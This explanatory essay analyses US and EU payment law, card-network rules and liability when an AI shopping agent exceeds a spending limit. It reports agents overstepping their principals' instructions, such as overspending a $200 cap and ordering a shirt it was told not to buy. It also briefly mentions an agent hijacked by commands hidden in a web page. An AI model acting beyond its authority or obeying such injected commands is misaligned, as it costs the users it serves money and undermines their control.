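In the US, Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit-card purchases. It protects consumers well against thieves but gives them little protection against their own agents.

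Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised only if another person started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The claim fails because the printer is a benefit and because the consumer handed over the means of payment. If a consumer gives a card to someone, such as a relative or co-worker, who then exceeds their authority, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer use it. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so it is unclear whether the rule applies to the agent directly. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer made the payment themselves and is liable anyway.

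The rules for a stolen card offer a comparison. A consumer who reports the loss within two business days of discovering it owes at most $50, according to Benton (2025) in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. The limit is generally $500 if they report it later, and there is no limit on liability for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first theft, if prompt notice would have prevented them. The bank can't charge more because the consumer was careless, even if they wrote the PIN on the card.

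| Who bought the $210.12 printer | What the consumer owes under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| A thief, and the consumer reported the stolen card in time | At most $50 |
| The consumer's agent, with a $200 instruction | $210.12 |

A hijacked agent falls between the two. Regulation E counts a payment as unauthorised if a criminal got the card through fraud, but an attacker who hides commands in a web page never gets the card, and the consumer willingly gave it to the agent. The bank and the customer could each make a reasonable argument about who bears the loss.

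After an agent overspends, the consumer should switch off the agent and tell the bank. Goodwin likewise treats notice to the bank as one of the few things that can shift responsibility away from the user.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, starts with a similar rule. State law decides whether the agent had authority, and apparent authority is enough. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, a cardholder who lets someone use the card is liable even if that person exceeds the authority given, unless the cardholder has already told the issuer to stop accepting that person's payments. The cardholder therefore owes $210.12, and the $50 cap on unauthorised use doesn't apply because the law treats this use as authorised.

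Credit cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.13* lists the wrong item, the wrong quantity and late delivery, but excludes complaints about the quality of goods the cardholder has accepted. Cardholders have 60 days from the statement to object, don't have to ask the shop first, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates.

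This shouldn't work for the printer, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered at the price the agent agreed to. It would work if the box contained a different model. After trying to settle with the shop, the cardholder can also raise any claim they have against it with the card issuer, but the agent's overspending doesn't give them one.

In practice the shop may lose anyway. Goodwin points out that a customer who dislikes what the agent chose has a reason to describe the problem as a failed delivery. If the issuer sides with the customer, the shop bears the loss, and a shop with too many of these reversals can face penalties or lose its ability to take cards. A large retailer can use a contract to make the agent's provider cover such losses, but a small print shop probably can't.

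### Wires and business payments

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in nearly the same form, governs business transfers and all wires. The written limit matters most for these payments, provided the bank has it.

Suppose a company's agent sends its bank an order to pay the shop $210.12. The bank checks the order using a security procedure it agreed on with the company, such as a digital signature. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order binds the company "whether or not authorized", in the words of the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*. The official commentary explains that a bank acting on an electronic message can't tell who sent it or what authority they had, so it relies on the security procedure. A $200 limit that exists only in the agent's instructions doesn't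 change this result.

But the bank must also prove that it obeyed any recorded customer instruction restricting which orders it may accept. The commentary, reprinted in the South Carolina Legislature's *Journal of the Senate*, mentions a ban on orders above a set amount and a list of approved payees. If the company had given its bank a $200 limit in time for the bank to act on it, the bank would lose the protection of the security procedure by paying $210.12. Ordinary agency law would then apply, and a bank that knew the limit could hardly claim it believed the agent was free to exceed it.

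The company probably would not get to keep the printer without paying for it. The commentary cites a 1986 Maryland case, in which an unauthorised transfer had paid a genuine debt, to show how a bank might recover the money by other legal routes.

The wording of the instruction also affects who is responsible. A soft limit doesn't restrict what the bank may accept, so a bank that warns and pays has followed the customer's wishes. With a $20 tolerance on a $200 limit, the bank becomes responsible only above $220.

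Article 4A has an exception for customers who can prove that the fraud came neither from anyone they had trusted with payments nor from anyone who got access or security information from a source they controlled. This is unlikely to help when the company's own agent sent the order. Article 4A also covers mistaken amounts. In the commentary's example, a sender means to pay $1,000 but orders $1,000,000. The sender normally owes the whole million and has to recover the excess from whoever received it. If the sender and the bank had agreed on a procedure to catch errors, and the bank skipped a step that would have caught this one, the sender owes only $1,000. A company whose agent might misplace a decimal point should ask its bank for such a procedure.

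| How the agent paid | Who bears the loss by default | What can change that |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or consumer transfer | The consumer | Telling the bank beforehand that the agent may no longer pay |
| Credit card | The cardholder | The same notice, or goods that aren't what the agent ordered |
| Wire or business transfer | The company | A recorded instruction to the bank not to accept orders above $200 |

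### The European refund right

Unlike these US rules, the EU's 2015 payment services directive lets payers reclaim the full amount of a payment they authorised if the authorisation didn't state an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending, their contract and the circumstances. Hotel and car-hire bills are obvious examples. The right covers payments that go through the seller, such as card payments. The payer has eight weeks to ask for a refund, and the bank then has ten business days to pay it or justify a refusal.

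The refund right seems to fit an agent's mandate, since the principal approves a maximum and learns the amount later. But the agent signs for an exact amount at the checkout, and if its signature counts as the payer's, the authorisation did state the amount. A payer who signed a €220 maximum would also struggle to argue that €210.12 was unexpected. A generous tolerance therefore weakens the refund right, much as it widens actual authority under US law. The right would be more useful for a mandate that gave no figure.

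In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a regulation to replace much of the directive. It needs formal adoption and then a transition of more than a year, so the directive still governs purchases at the end of 2026. The European Commission's 2023 draft would have extended the unconditional refund for direct debits to cover card payments that a merchant starts on its own. If an agent's purchases counted as such payments, payers could get a refund without showing that the amount was unexpected, and shops would have good reason to turn agents away.

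### What the card networks did in 2026

Visa and Mastercard both issued new rules or guidance for agent payments, which Goodwin reads as an attempt to slow adoption and make users define precisely what they are delegating. Visa requires companies that let users pay through AI agents to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, apply controls that match what the user delegated, and keep transaction records. Following these rules probably protects a company from network fines, but a customer can still sue if an agent exceeds its authority.

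American Express went further and promised to pay for some mistakes. It announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026, as a commitment for the future, and American Express' *The next generation of commerce* lists the conditions:

- The customer has a US credit card that American Express issued.
- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express a record of what the customer wanted, which the customer has authenticated.
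- The purchase deviates from that record.
- The customer has first tried to return the goods, where that is possible.

An eligible customer could get back the full price and other reasonable costs the error caused. American Express may exclude vague wishes and can change the terms at any time.

If the record set a limit of $200 including tax and shipping, the $210.12 printer would exceed it, and the customer could claim after trying to return the printer. If the record allowed a 10% tolerance, there would be no error to cover. If it gave only "$200", the customer might have to argue about whether that included tax. This cover therefore works best for people who state a precise hard limit, and it pays nothing to someone whose tolerance let through a printer they didn't want.

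American Express is unusually well placed to offer this because it acts as the issuer, the network and the shop's payment processor, so it can see both sides of the transaction. On most other cards, separate companies play these roles and would have to agree on who reimburses whom.

### What a signed mandate proves

A signed mandate that contains the limits, keys and a hash of the checkout is good evidence that the principal approved those limits, that the agent's key signed for this purchase, and that nobody changed the total afterwards. A verifier that let through a $210.12 purchase under a signed $200 maximum would have trouble blaming anyone else.

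The signature can't show that the signed limits matched what the principal asked for. If the agent wrote $2,000 instead of $200 and the principal approved it, the signature is evidence against the principal. It also doesn't show whether the printer works with the office's laptops.

This also affects the earlier workaround of signing a $220 maximum and telling the agent to use the extra $20 only for tax and shipping. If the agent spends the whole $220 on a more expensive printer, the mandate shows that the payment was within its limits. The condition is recorded only in the chat, which the agent's provider keeps. The principal could still complain to the provider but would have little evidence to show the bank or the shop.

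Evidence can also fail because it is spread across several companies. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes an agent told to find a shirt for under $30 but not buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The retailer has an order from the customer's account, the AI provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The agent may have used permission to shop that the customer had granted weeks earlier.

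Luitel wants each record to link the user's account, the agent and the task, with limits specific to the task, a check before each action, and protection against later changes. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill doesn't expressly require records that connect across companies.

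Even perfect records wouldn't settle every dispute, because the parties may agree on the facts but disagree about what the instruction implied. Goodwin's example is a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs, collect their bags and check them in again. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an unspoken condition. Goodwin suggests that providers state how much discretion the agent has over details the user didn't mention, which would at least settle who was responsible for checking the connection time.

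### Who should bear the loss

**The user** bears most losses now, and some AI providers want to keep it that way. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that the commercial terms of one of the largest providers make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The best argument for this is that the user picks the limit and knows what they want. Users who expect to pay would set tight caps and have the agent ask for approval more often. But the provider would have little reason to make its defaults equally strict, since loose defaults let more purchases go through.

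Few people argue that **the shop** should pay, though it often does when a customer disputes a credit-card charge. Shops that expected these losses would want to see the principal's limit or have the principal confirm the order. Seeing the limit would tell them how much they could charge, and requiring confirmation would defeat the purpose of an agent that buys alone.

**The bank** is the party regulators can reach. New York's acting financial regulator, Kaitlin Asrow, said in June 2026 that her department was working out how its consumer protections should apply to agents. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce* expects the department to hold the regulated firm behind the product responsible, because it already does when a bank's outside suppliers cause cyber risks. No such rule exists yet. Banks that had to pay would impose their own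 caps or block agents altogether, as JPMorgan has done. Their trade group, the Bank Policy Institute, hasn't proposed an answer. In its *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), its representative asks Congress and regulators to consider what should happen after an unauthorised payment.

**The AI provider** should pay when its software exceeds its instructions, according to a New York state enforcement attorney cited in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The same attorney warned that terms of service might not fully protect agent makers and that consumers could try product liability claims (Hill, *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*, 2026). There is a strong practical argument for making the provider pay, because only the provider can fix a flaw that affects thousands of customers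 at once.

Its weakness is that a provider gains very little from each good purchase. In the earlier example of a $30 gain and a $40 loss, paying beat refusing when the principal was more than 57% likely to want the purchase. Suppose the provider earns a $2 commission on each purchase that the principal keeps:

| How much of the $40 loss the provider bears | It gains by paying when the chance that the principal wants the purchase is above |
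|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| $2.67 | 57% |
| All of it | 95% |

A provider that bears nothing gains from every purchase, however doubtful, and one that bears everything would refuse many that the principal wanted. The two agree only if the provider's share of the loss equals its share of the gain, which here is one-fifteenth. But $2.67 per mistake is a weak reason to repair a faulty model. (The provider's reputation would add something.)

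A reasonable compromise is to treat breaches of a recorded hard limit differently from doubtful choices that don't breach one. If the software pays $900 under a signed $200 maximum, there was no judgement to make, so the provider or the verifier that let the payment through should bear the whole loss. If it pays $210.12 under an instruction that gave only the figure "$200", the user could have been clearer, so the provider should bear only a small share.

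If the principal could keep the printer and get back the $10.12 above the limit, someone willing to pay $215 would have a reason to set the limit at $200 and hope the agent overspent. Requiring the principal to return the printer before getting a refund, as American Express plans to do where possible, removes most of that incentive.
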